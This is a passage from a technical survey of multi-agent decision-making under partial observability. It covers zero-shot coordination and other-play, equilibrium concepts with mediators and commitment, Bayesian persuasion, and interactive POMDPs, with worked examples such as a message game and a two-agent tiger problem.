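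*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, and points out that a channel that makes all observations public would make the problem centralised again. Yet Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. These findings are compatible, because the worst case can include messages that carry too large a penalty to be worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein also identified easier classes and gave polynomial-time algorithms for some problems in which the agents must reach a goal.

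When rewards are discounted, agents can use a finite plan even if the run never ends. Cunha and colleagues give a formula for a horizon beyond which the remaining rewards hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, planning 44 steps is enough to get within 0.1 of the best expected total.

### When different designers set the policies

Suppose two companies each build an agent for the common version of the message game. Each company writes a joint policy, checks that it earns 1, and keeps one of its two agents. Together, the two kept agents earn 1 if the companies chose the same code and 0 if they chose different codes. The codes can differ even though both companies maximised $J$ correctly, because $J$ has two maximisers.

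Researchers in machine learning call training of this kind self-play, and measure how well its results combine by cross-play. For two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the cross-play score is

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1,\pi_2')+J(\pi_1',\pi_2)\big]$$

If each company picks a code by tossing a coin, the self-play score is 1 and the expected cross-play score is 0.5. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule such designers should agree on if they can't agree on the policies themselves. They call this problem zero-shot coordination because the agents have to coordinate without having practised together.

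In one game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Training by self-play leads an agent to settle on one of the nine, but strangers trained independently this way match only one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. They would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

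Other-play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues propose, builds this reasoning into the objective. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves all probabilities and rewards unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, the objective for two agents is

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

with every symmetry equally likely. In other words, a joint policy has to do well when one agent may have all its labels switched.

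In the message game, swapping $x$ and $y$ is a symmetry, but swapping $L$ and $R$ is not, because their probabilities differ. A policy that relies on a code is always right if the agents' labels agree and always wrong if they don't. Random relabelling makes the two cases equally likely, so the policy scores 0.5 on average. A policy in which agent 2 ignores the message and guesses $R$ scores 0.7 whether or not the labels agree. No policy scores higher, because after random relabelling both messages are equally likely in either state. Other-play therefore selects the equilibrium worth 0.7, which someone designing both agents would reject.

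This advice assumes that the partner also uses other-play. A partner trained by self-play would never pull the lever worth 0.9, so the best response to a population of such partners is to pull one of the other nine at random (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*).

### Results in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange information through a limited number of hints. The best possible score is 25. Since the colours are interchangeable, Hu and colleagues used permutations of the colours as their symmetries. With one training method, agents scored 23.97 on average with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Other-play raised the score with partners from other runs to 15.32 and left the score with training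 partners almost unchanged. When agents were also trained to predict whether a card is playable, other-play raised the score with partners from other runs from 17.65 to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, which is a large difference, though the sample is small. For each of the 20 decks, one person played with the other-play agent and a different person played with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3.

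### Does random relabelling capture the problem?

Hu and colleagues argued that if both designers use other-play, neither can gain by changing its learning rule. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument, because it assumes that all policies that maximise $J_{\mathrm{OP}}$ work together. They formalise the setting as the label-free coordination game. Each designer gets its own randomly relabelled copy of the same Dec-POMDP and trains a joint policy for it. The score is the expected reward of a team with one agent from each designer.

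Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round the agents get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. At first they can only pull a lever at random. If they match, they can guarantee a match in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching levers. Either rule earns 0.5 on average and maximises $J_{\mathrm{OP}}$. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5.

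Treutlein and colleagues solve this by giving all designers the same function for ranking the tied policies. In their experiments, the function is a neural network with fixed random weights. They prove that the result is optimal in the label-free game, but argue that this shows a problem with the game's definition, because a shared arbitrary ranking is itself a convention and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary conventions. They suggest instead allowing designers to agree on general ideas but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so this version has no straightforward formal definition.

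Another objection to other-play is that it needs a list of the game's symmetries. The colours in Hanabi are obviously interchangeable, but Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is in general as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. A small change in reward can also break a symmetry. If sending $y$ reduces the reward by 0.01 in the message game, the messages are no longer interchangeable, and $J_{\mathrm{OP}}$ equals $J$. The best code then uses $y$ for the rarer state $L$ and has an expected return of 0.997, while the reverse code has 0.993. If two designers both find the exact maximum, their agents will coordinate perfectly, but if one designer stops at the reverse code, every guess will be wrong.

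Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, replace the given symmetries with learned ones. They look for relabellings that turn optimal policies into other optimal policies, even if this changes the game's individual rewards or transitions. For example, if one convention gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives it a step later, both have the same return without discounting, but swapping them isn't a symmetry in the original sense. Training with the wider set of symmetries led to better cross-play than training with the original set.

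The set of relabellings must not be too wide, however. If it included every possible transformation of policies, an agent would have to prepare for partners that play badly, and would end up with a best response to random play. Other-play reduces to self-play when the set contains only the relabelling that changes nothing. Muglich and colleagues also rule out a set tailored to one favourite policy, since choosing that set would amount to choosing a convention.

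Agents can also learn to respect symmetries without identifying them first. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for randomness during training. The paper proves that with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the training always reaches the same joint policy, which treats interchangeable labels alike. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, a small bonus led to scores of 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. A bonus five times as large led to 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play.

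The method can fail where coordination requires precise behaviour. Forkel and colleagues use a game much like the message game. Agent 1 sees a cat or a dog with equal probability and can turn a light on or off as a signal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one −10, so a code earns 10 in self-play but −10 against the reverse code. Agent 1 can also quit for a reward of 1, or reveal the animal, which reduces the reward by 3 but guarantees 7 without any convention. Their method learns to reveal the animal. If revealing instead reduced the reward by 8, it could still earn 2, but with a large bonus agent 2 guesses too randomly during training for revealing to earn more than quitting, so agent 1 learns to quit.

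### Partners that understand the labels

Human partners and language models don't treat labels as interchangeable. This can help them coordinate, but only if they interpret the labels in the same way. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a version of the cat and dog game in which revealing the animal guarantees a score of 5. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog and described this as the natural convention.

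Alphabetical order isn't reliable either. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so models with descriptions in different languages could choose opposite codes. When Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently revealed the animal. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where partners have to develop a convention as they play.

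Newer models do much better on larger games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as programs, test them in self-play and revise them for up to two hours, with the stated aim of working well with unknown partners. In Overcooked V2, one of the test games, two cooks share a kitchen. On two layouts where the cooks have to form a convention during play, the best of four earlier methods scored 6 and 23 in cross-play, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 and 218. Programs written by different models also worked well together. Shared training data may have helped, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six layouts, and its programs still outperformed the four earlier methods on all of them.

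Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game, which the label-free setting doesn't allow. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave the models a written description of conventions that human players use. They then paired the resulting policies with bots trained on records of human games, from the benchmark *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the written conventions.

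| Method | Cross-play with the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bonus for randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows that a method can do almost perfectly in cross-play between its own runs and still coordinate badly with partners that use human conventions. Cross-play between runs of one method is a poor substitute for cross-play with the partners an agent will meet. The last row comes from a network trained in self-play with an extra reward for matching the program's actions.

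### When a planner combines different rewards

A designer who sets all the policies can also combine different rewards into one by adding them. But the sum doesn't determine how the agents should divide it. In the mixed version of the message game, every plan in which agent 2 guesses $L$ in state $L$ reaches the largest possible sum, 1.3. If agent 2 also guesses $L$ with probability $q$ in state $R$, agent 1 gets $0.3+0.7q$ and agent 2 gets $1-0.7q$. Messages are honest at $q=0$, and agent 2 always guesses $L$ at $q=1$.

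Weighting the agents' rewards doesn't solve the problem. If agent 1's reward counts for slightly more, the designer should set $q=1$, and if it counts for slightly less, $q=0$. With equal weights every $q$ is equally good, so no weighted sum singles out the even division of 0.65 each. The best $q$ also depends on the units used for each agent's reward. Doubling all of agent 2's rewards would not change what agent 2 prefers, but it would make honest messages the only way to maximise the sum.

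Wray, Kumar and Zilberstein (2018), in *Integrated cooperation and competition in multi-agent decision-making*, keep the group's goal separate from the individual ones. Their cooperative-competitive process is a POSG with an additional group reward $R_0$. Let $J_0$ be the expected group reward of a joint policy and $J_0^*$ its maximum. The designer chooses a slack $\delta$, which limits how much group reward the agents may give up, and permits only joint policies with

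$$J_0^*-J_0(\pi)\le\delta$$

Each agent then maximises its own expected reward among the policies that keep the team within this limit, given the other agents' policies. A solution is a combination of policies in which every agent does this. If all reward functions are equal and $\delta=0$, the objective is that of a Dec-POMDP. If $\delta$ is large enough to permit every policy, a solution is a Nash equilibrium. Wray and colleagues also define a reversed version, which picks the equilibrium with the highest group reward among those that give each agent nearly its best possible reward.

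In the mixed version, let the group reward be 1 for a right guess, so that $J_0^*=1$. With no slack, agent 1 has to be honest, and agents 1 and 2 get rewards of 0.3 and 1. With a slack of 0.2, agent 1 can send the message for $L$ two sevenths of the time when the state is $R$. Agent 2 still does best to believe the message, and the rewards are 0.5 and 0.8. But with a slack of 0.5, agent 1 would want to mislead agent 2 so often that agent 2 would ignore the message. Only the uninformative equilibria remain, with rewards of 0 and 0.7, so both agents do worse than with a slack of 0.2.

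Wray and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations with two robots on a small grid. The group reward was higher when the robots were close together, and each robot could also earn an individual reward by pushing a box. In one version, the individual rewards followed a prisoner's dilemma. The robots left their boxes alone when there was no slack, but with a lot of slack both pushed and earned less. In another version, where pushing paid more when the robots were together, individual rewards rose with the slack. Two physical robots behaved the same way. The algorithm uses policies with limited memory, so it guarantees only that the group reward stays within the slack of the best value it finds, which may be below the true maximum.

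The slack doesn't determine which agent benefits from it. In both simulations one robot could exploit the other, largely because of the order in which the algorithm updated their policies. Wray and colleagues leave the question of how to divide the slack fairly to future work, but suggest guaranteeing each agent a share. In the message game with a slack of 0.2, agent 1 uses all of the slack because agent 2 has nothing to gain from a wrong guess. If each agent could use only half, agent 1 would get 0.4 and agent 2 would get 0.9.

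## Objectives that assume a mediator or a binding commitment

A designer who sets every policy can impose any plan, including the one that gives each agent 0.65 in the mixed version of the message game. Under weaker arrangements, a mediator can recommend policies that the agents may ignore, or one agent can bind itself to a policy before play starts. Several common definitions of the objective assume a mediator or a binding commitment, although the POSG's tuple includes neither.

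The mixed version is a useful test because agent 1 earns nothing there without help. Agent 1 wants the guess $L$ in both states. In a Nash equilibrium it therefore always sends a message that makes this guess as likely as possible, so agent 2 guesses $L$ with the same probability $g$ in both states. This gives agent 2

$$0.3g+0.7(1-g)=0.7-0.4g$$

Agent 2 could get 0.7 by always guessing $R$, so $g$ must be 0. In every Nash equilibrium, agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 0.7.

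### Recommendations from a mediator

A correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974, adds a trusted mediator. The mediator draws a combination of complete plans from a probability distribution $\mu$ that all the agents know, and privately tells each agent which plan to follow. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying when the others obey. For every plan $q_i$ that agent $i$ might receive and every alternative $q_i'$, this means

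$$\sum_{q_{-i}}\mu(q_i,q_{-i})\,\big[J_i(q_i,q_{-i})-J_i(q_i',q_{-i})\big]\ge 0$$

In the common version, the mediator can toss a coin to choose a code and tell both agents the result, so both get 1. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations. A mediator therefore adds solutions, and somebody still has to choose among them, usually by maximising the agents' total reward.

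A plan in a POSG covers many possible histories, so it matters when the agent learns the plan. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, each agent receives its whole plan before play begins. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) proposed instead that the agent receive each recommended action only when it reaches the corresponding decision.

They illustrate the difference with a job application. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) also works through this example. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability, knows which, and sends either an eager or a generic letter. The company sees only the letter. Both kinds of applicant want the job, but the company wants only strong ones. In every normal-form correlated equilibrium, the company rejects everyone, so it gets 6 and the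 applicant gets 0.

An extensive-form mediator can do better by secretly choosing one of the letters as a password. It tells a strong applicant to send the password, tells a weak one to send either letter at random, and tells the company to accept only the password. A weak applicant can only guess the password, and is right half the time. The company now gets 6.5 on average and the applicant 3.5. The scheme would fail if the applicant received the whole plan in advance, because a weak applicant would then know which letter a strong one would send.

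The mixed version has the same structure, but agent 1 can guess the password half the time. After receiving the password, agent 2 would therefore give $L$ a probability of only $0.3/(0.3+0.35)$, or 0.46, and would guess $R$. No other extensive-form scheme helps. In state $R$ agent 1 can always pick a message at random, which produces the guess $L$ at least half as often as in state $L$. That is too often for agent 2 to follow a recommendation to guess $L$.

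If there were three possible messages, agent 1 would guess the password only a third of the time. Agent 2 would then follow the recommendation, because state $L$ would have a probability of 0.56 after the password, and the agents would get 0.53 and 0.77. A normal-form mediator would still achieve nothing, because agent 1 would know its whole plan and send the best message in both states. The extensive-form concept thus assumes that agent 1 cannot obtain the recommendation for state $L$ when the state is $R$, either because the mediator sees what the agents see or because something else prevents it.

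A mediator that sends signals throughout the game also helps when the agents don't know exactly how much the others discount future rewards. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) proves that every finite stochastic game has approximate extensive-form correlated equilibria that still hold when the agents are slightly wrong about each other's discounting. The known result for Nash equilibrium applies only to games with an equilibrium payoff that holds for all sufficiently long horizons, and it is an open problem whether every finite stochastic game has such a payoff.

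### Agreeing before the recommendations arrive

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent decides whether to take part before it receives any recommendation. If it takes part, it has to obey. If it opts out, it chooses its own policy without learning what the mediator drew. The condition for every agent $i$ and every plan $q_i'$ is

$$\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[J_i(q_i,q_{-i})\big]\ge\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[J_i(q_i',q_{-i})\big]$$

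This condition is much weaker. In the mixed version, suppose the mediator tosses a coin to choose $x$ or $y$ as the password. Agent 1 must always send the password in state $L$ and send it with probability 3/7 in state $R$. Agent 2 must guess $L$ after the password and $R$ otherwise. Agent 1 gets $0.3+0.7\times\tfrac37=0.6$. If it opted out, it would get 0.5, because it would send the password by chance half the time. Agent 2 gets 0.7, which is also the most it can get without knowing the password.

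Both agents are therefore willing to take part, but agent 1 would not obey if it had a choice. When the mediator tells it to send $y$ in state $R$, the password is probably $x$, and when the mediator tells it to send $x$, the password is probably $y$. The coarse concept suits agents that can hand over control in advance, but it poorly describes what agents would do if they were free to disobey.

Cai and colleagues, like other researchers who study learning, nevertheless often adopt the coarse correlated equilibrium when rewards differ. It is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. It also fits the way agents learn, because if every agent keeps its regret low, meaning that no fixed policy would have earned it much more over the whole run, the agents' average joint play approaches such an equilibrium.

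The result is a joint distribution, however, so the agents may need a shared source of randomness when they act. Cai and colleagues include random seeds among the inputs to their policies. If the two agents in the example drew their passwords separately, agent 2 would be right only half the time and would do better to always guess $R$.

### Reports to the mediator

In a communication equilibrium, agents also report what they have observed to the mediator at each decision, and the mediator replies with a recommendation that may depend on everything the agents have reported so far. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) defines a communication equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game with such a mediator added. Agents may lie, stay silent or disobey. But by the revelation principle, anything a mediator can achieve in equilibrium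 can also be achieved in an equilibrium where the agents report honestly and follow its recommendations.

Such a mediator can't help agent 1 in the mixed version. If reporting $L$ made the guess $L$ more likely, agent 1 would report $L$ in state $R$ too. The guess $L$ is therefore equally likely in both states, and the calculation for Nash equilibrium again gives 0 and 0.7. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* describes communication equilibrium as the limit of what players can achieve by communicating, so talking before the guess wouldn't help either, however long it went on.

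Zhang and Sandholm also consider agents that can withhold information but can't lie about it, for example because they have to show proof. The mediator can then tell agent 2 to guess $R$ whenever agent 1 is silent. It recommends $L$ if agent 1 reports $L$, and $L$ with probability 3/7 if agent 1 reports $R$. The agents get 0.6 and 0.7, and neither gains by disobeying, though each is free to.

### How hard the equilibria are to compute

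*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) explains that, for two players with one move each, the best equilibrium is easy to compute if the players can correlate their actions or if one of them can commit to a policy. The results are more mixed when information is hidden over time. The following table covers games written as trees, with chance moves and any number of players. "Best" means the highest total reward.

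| Concept | What the agent receives | What it is free to do | Finding one | Finding the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated | its whole plan at the start | disobey | open problem | PSPACE-hard |
| Extensive-form correlated | one action at each decision | disobey | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Normal-form coarse correlated | its whole plan, after agreeing to obey | opt out at the start | polynomial time | NP-hard |
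| Communication | one action after each report | lie, stay silent or disobey | polynomial time | polynomial time |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions one can check in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that no fast algorithm exists for them. The results in the first three rows come from Cheval and colleagues and earlier work they survey. They found that the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in one-move games, but that in game trees the best normal-form correlated equilibrium is the harder one to find, unless two complexity classes turn out to be equal.

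The proof uses a small game in which one player sets $n$ variables to true or false. Other players know the earlier variables and can bet on the next one. To keep them from betting, the mediator has to make all $2^n$ settings equally likely, so even in a small game, the best equilibrium can require a distribution over exponentially many outcomes.

Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difficulty of the extensive-form and coarse concepts to limits on the mediator's memory. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator may base each recommendation only on the current agent's own information, as if it had forgotten everything about the others. A mediator that remembers every report can find its best policy by solving a linear programme. They argue that many applications of correlated equilibrium should use communication equilibrium instead, since a rational mediator would not ignore what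 it knows.

The general method for finding one extensive-form correlated equilibrium runs in polynomial time but, according to *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019), works only on extremely small games. The tree of a POSG also grows exponentially with the horizon. To avoid this growth, Cai and colleagues assume strategy independence of beliefs and informative observations, meaning that different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agents will observe.

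### Commitment to an announced policy

A mediator has influence only because the agents know in advance how it will respond. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader has the same power, because it can't change the policy it has announced. Cunha and colleagues give the leader's objective as

$$\max_{\pi_1}\;\max_{\pi_2\in\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi_1)}J_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The second maximum means that a follower with several best responses picks the one the leader prefers.

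Suppose agent 1 in the mixed version commits to sending $x$ always in state $L$ and with probability 3/7 in state $R$. After $x$, agent 2's belief is

$$\Pr(L\mid x)=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac37}=0.5$$

and after $y$ it is certain of $R$. If it breaks the tie towards $L$, it guesses $L$ whenever it receives $x$, which happens 60% of the time. Agent 1 therefore gets 0.6. Agent 2 is right whenever the state is $L$ and whenever it receives $y$, so it gets $0.3+0.4=0.7$, the same as without the commitment.

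Agent 1 can't do better than 0.6. Agent 2's beliefs that the state is $L$ after the messages must average to its initial belief of 0.3, and it guesses $L$ only if its belief is at least 0.5. If it guessed $L$ more than 60% of the time, the average would exceed 0.3. The tie-breaking rule makes little difference. If agent 1 sends $x$ in state $R$ with probability 0.42 instead of 3/7, agent 2's belief after $x$ is slightly above 0.5, and agent 1 gets 0.594.

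*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers for a prosecutor (the sender) and a judge (the receiver). The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet rationally convicts 60% of defendants. The general method is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and find the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. The sender's highest possible expected payoff is the value of this function at the receiver's initial belief. Here the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty reaches 0.5, so the concave function rises in a straight line to that point and equals 0.6 at the initial belief of 0.3.

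The rewards and observations of the mixed version have not changed. The only addition is the assumption that agent 1 can commit. Agent 1 needs this power because, once agent 2 guesses $L$ after $x$, agent 1 would rather send $x$ every time and get 1. This solution is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the game without the commitment, although Cunha and colleagues call leader-follower solutions Nash equilibria.

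The outcome also depends on which agent leads. If agent 2 announces its policy first, it should always guess $R$, and the rewards are 0 and 0.7 again. In the common version, the leader can announce a code, and both agents get 1. In the opposed version, agent 1 gets −0.7 with or without commitment. A leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could announce its equilibrium policy, and the follower's equilibrium policy is a best response to that.

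### Do these objectives solve a different game?

Mathematically, these solutions belong to a different game, so an agent without a mediator or a way to commit can reasonably object to them. If agent 1 merely behaves as though it had committed, agent 2 has no reason to believe it and keeps guessing $R$. A communication equilibrium is by definition a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, and one could also add a binding announcement to the POSG as an extra first step. Whether to make these additions depends on whether the agents actually have a mediator or can commit.

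Sometimes agents do have a mediator or a way to make binding commitments. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law obliges the prosecutor to report the full result of the investigation. Zhang and Sandholm mention ridesharing companies, which know more than any one driver and give drivers advice they can refuse. Without a mediator, three or more agents can sometimes reproduce its private recommendations by talking among themselves, but two agents generally can't because each hears everything the other says.

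Published policies are common in security. Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, cite leader-follower models that helped place checkpoints and dog units at Los Angeles airport and schedule patrols in the Port of Boston. Chang, Erera and White (2014), in *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games*, model the manager of a liquid egg plant as the leader and an attacker who wants to poison the eggs as the follower. They assume the attacker knows the manager's policy. They concede this may give the attacker an unrealistic advantage, but consider the assumption reasonable when a small group studies a large organisation. The attacker doesn't see the manager's observations, so can only infer what the manager will do next.

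The leader also has to predict the follower's best response, which requires knowing the follower's rewards. Chang and White point out that a defender may not know what an attacker wants, what the attacker has observed, or whether the attacker is rational. They therefore have the leader plan for the worst case.

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank whose messages become less persuasive as its credibility weakens. In the mixed version, suppose agent 1's announced policy determines the message with probability $c$, and otherwise agent 1 chooses the message freely without agent 2 knowing. When it chooses freely, agent 1 sends $x$ if agent 2 answers $x$ with $L$, so in state $R$ agent 2 receives $x$ with probability at least $1-c$. Agent 2 will guess $L$ after $x$ only if this probability is at most 3/7. If $c$ is at least 4/7, agent 1 can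 still get 0.6 by announcing a policy that sends $x$ less often in state $R$, which offsets its free choices. If $c$ is lower, agent 2 always guesses $R$ and agent 1 gets 0.

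## Best response to a model of the other agents

Without a mediator or a way to commit, an agent can still choose a policy if it has an opinion about what the others will do. Suppose agent $i$ expresses this opinion as a probability distribution $\rho$ over the other agents' policies. Its objective is then

$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{-i}\sim\rho}\big[J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]$$

Because the formula averages over the others' policies, each policy of agent $i$ has a single expected reward, and the agent can pick the policy with the highest, as in a POMDP. Kadane and Larkey defended this view for games in general. It doesn't require the other agents to be rational or anyone to be in equilibrium. But the agent needs a source for $\rho$, and when the state is hidden, it also has to revise $\rho$ during play from observations that may reveal the others' actions only indirectly.

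Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi addressed the revision problem with the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). It describes the situation from one agent's point of view, whereas a POSG describes all the agents from outside. *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) presents I-POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs as complementary frameworks.

### The interactive POMDP

A POMDP agent has beliefs about the state of the environment. In an I-POMDP, agent $i$ has beliefs about interactive states $(s,m_j)$, which combine a physical state $s$ with a model $m_j$ of the other agent. The model contains whatever agent $i$ needs to predict agent $j$'s next action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow two kinds:

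- A subintentional model predicts actions without referring to beliefs or goals. For example, it may make all actions equally likely, or assume that agent $j$ chooses them with fixed but unknown frequencies.
- An intentional model treats agent $j$ as rational. It consists of a belief $b_j$ together with agent $j$'s actions, observations, reward function, optimality criterion and knowledge of how the environment works. To predict what agent $j$ will do, agent $i$ solves agent $j$'s planning problem.

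They also assume that no agent can observe or directly change another agent's model. Agent $i$ can influence agent $j$'s belief only through what agent $j$ observes.

After each action and observation, agent $i$ updates its belief in four steps:

1. For every interactive state it considers possible, it predicts agent $j$'s action. If an intentional model has several optimal actions, agent $i$ treats them as equally likely.
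2. It computes how the two actions together may have changed the physical state.
3. For every observation that agent $j$ might have made, it carries out agent $j$'s own update, which gives a new model of agent $j$.
4. It gives more weight to the combinations that make its own observation likely, and rescales the probabilities.

As a formula, this is

$$b_i'(s',m_j')\;\propto\;\sum_{s,\,m_j}b_i(s,m_j)\sum_{a_j}\Pr(a_j\mid m_j)\sum_{o_j}P(s',\mathbf o\mid s,\mathbf a)\,\big[m_j'=\mathrm{upd}(m_j,a_j,o_j)\big]$$

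The bracket equals 1 if agent $j$'s update turns $m_j$ into $m_j'$, and 0 otherwise. The factor $\Pr(a_j\mid m_j)$ replaces the unknown policy $\pi_j$. Agent 2 could not compute a belief in the message game because it did not know this policy.

The Bellman equation changes in the same way:

$$U(b_i)=\max_{a_i}\Big\{\sum_{s,\,m_j}b_i(s,m_j)\sum_{a_j}\Pr(a_j\mid m_j)\,R_i(s,\mathbf a)+\gamma\sum_{o_i}\Pr(o_i\mid a_i,b_i)\,U(b_i^{a_i,o_i})\Big\}$$

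*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out that planning and belief updates depend on each other when an agent models other agents. To update its belief, agent $i$ has to solve agent $j$'s planning problem. To plan, it has to simulate how its own actions will change agent $j$'s belief.

Interactive POMDPs keep several useful properties of POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that the belief over interactive states is a sufficient statistic, so agent $i$ can discard its history. If beliefs are nested only to a finite depth, value iteration converges to a unique solution, and each iteration multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. For a finite horizon, $U$ is also piecewise linear and convex. Free information therefore can't lower agent $i$'s expected reward, as long as agent $j$ doesn't find out about it and react.

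However, to earn on average what it expects, an I-POMDP agent also needs correct probabilities for agent $j$'s models, and the POSG doesn't provide them. Planning is also harder, because agent $j$'s belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many interactive states even if there are only two physical ones. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) adds that one can't simply use a standard POMDP solver, since the transition function would have to include solutions to the other agents' planning problems.

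### Levels of nesting

Agent $j$ may have beliefs about models of agent $i$, which may contain beliefs about agent $j$, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build finite versions of this hierarchy from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the others' actions as noise in the environment, so it solves an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about which level-0 or subintentional model describes the other agent. In general, an agent at level $l$ considers models up to level $l-1$.

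The infinite hierarchy is only asymptotically computable, meaning that successively deeper finite versions may approximate its solution but no finite computation yields it exactly. The obstacle is self-reference, because an agent with no limit on the depth of its models would have to model the other agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no program can solve for every case.

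An agent that stops at level $l$ assigns zero probability to opponents that reason at least as deeply as it does. If two such agents meet, each can be right about the other only if the other's level is lower than its own. This can't be true for both, so at least one of them is wrong.

An agent at level $l$ with up to $M$ models per level has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. With a finite horizon, solving an I-POMDP is usually PSPACE-complete, like solving a POMDP, whereas solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. An I-POMDP agent predicts the other agents' policies and optimises only its own.

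### The tiger problem with two agents

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested the approach on a tiger problem in which two agents face the same doors. If either agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random. Each agent hears growls that indicate the tiger's location with 85% accuracy, as before, and also hears a creak or silence that indicates with 90% accuracy what the other agent did. An agent's reward depends only on its own action and the tiger's location, so agent 2 matters to agent 1 only because it can make the tiger move.

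Suppose agent 1 knows that agent 2 starts with even odds on the tiger's location. Both listen, and agent 1 hears a growl from the left and no creak. Agent 1 now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. It also knows that agent 2 heard a growl and now assigns the left a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15. Agent 1 therefore believes with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$ that agent 2 also favours the left.

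In the main comparison, agent 1 models agent 2 as a level-0 agent and gives equal weight to every initial belief agent 2 might hold, from 0 to 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this level-1 agent with one that solves an ordinary POMDP and treats agent 2 as noise that opens each door 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing. An agent with one step left would open each door this often if its belief was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, because it would open one door only if its belief was below 0.1 and the other only if it was above 0.9.

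With one step to go, the two approaches therefore give agent 1 the same expected reward. With two steps, the I-POMDP gives a higher one because it takes into account that agent 2 behaves differently when it has another step left. With three steps, the advantage grows because agent 1 can also keep track of agent 2's belief. After agent 1 has listened once and heard a growl from the left and no creak, it predicts agent 2's next action much more precisely:

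| Agent 2's next action | I-POMDP | POMDP with noise |
|---|---|---|
| open the left door | 0.009 | 0.1 |
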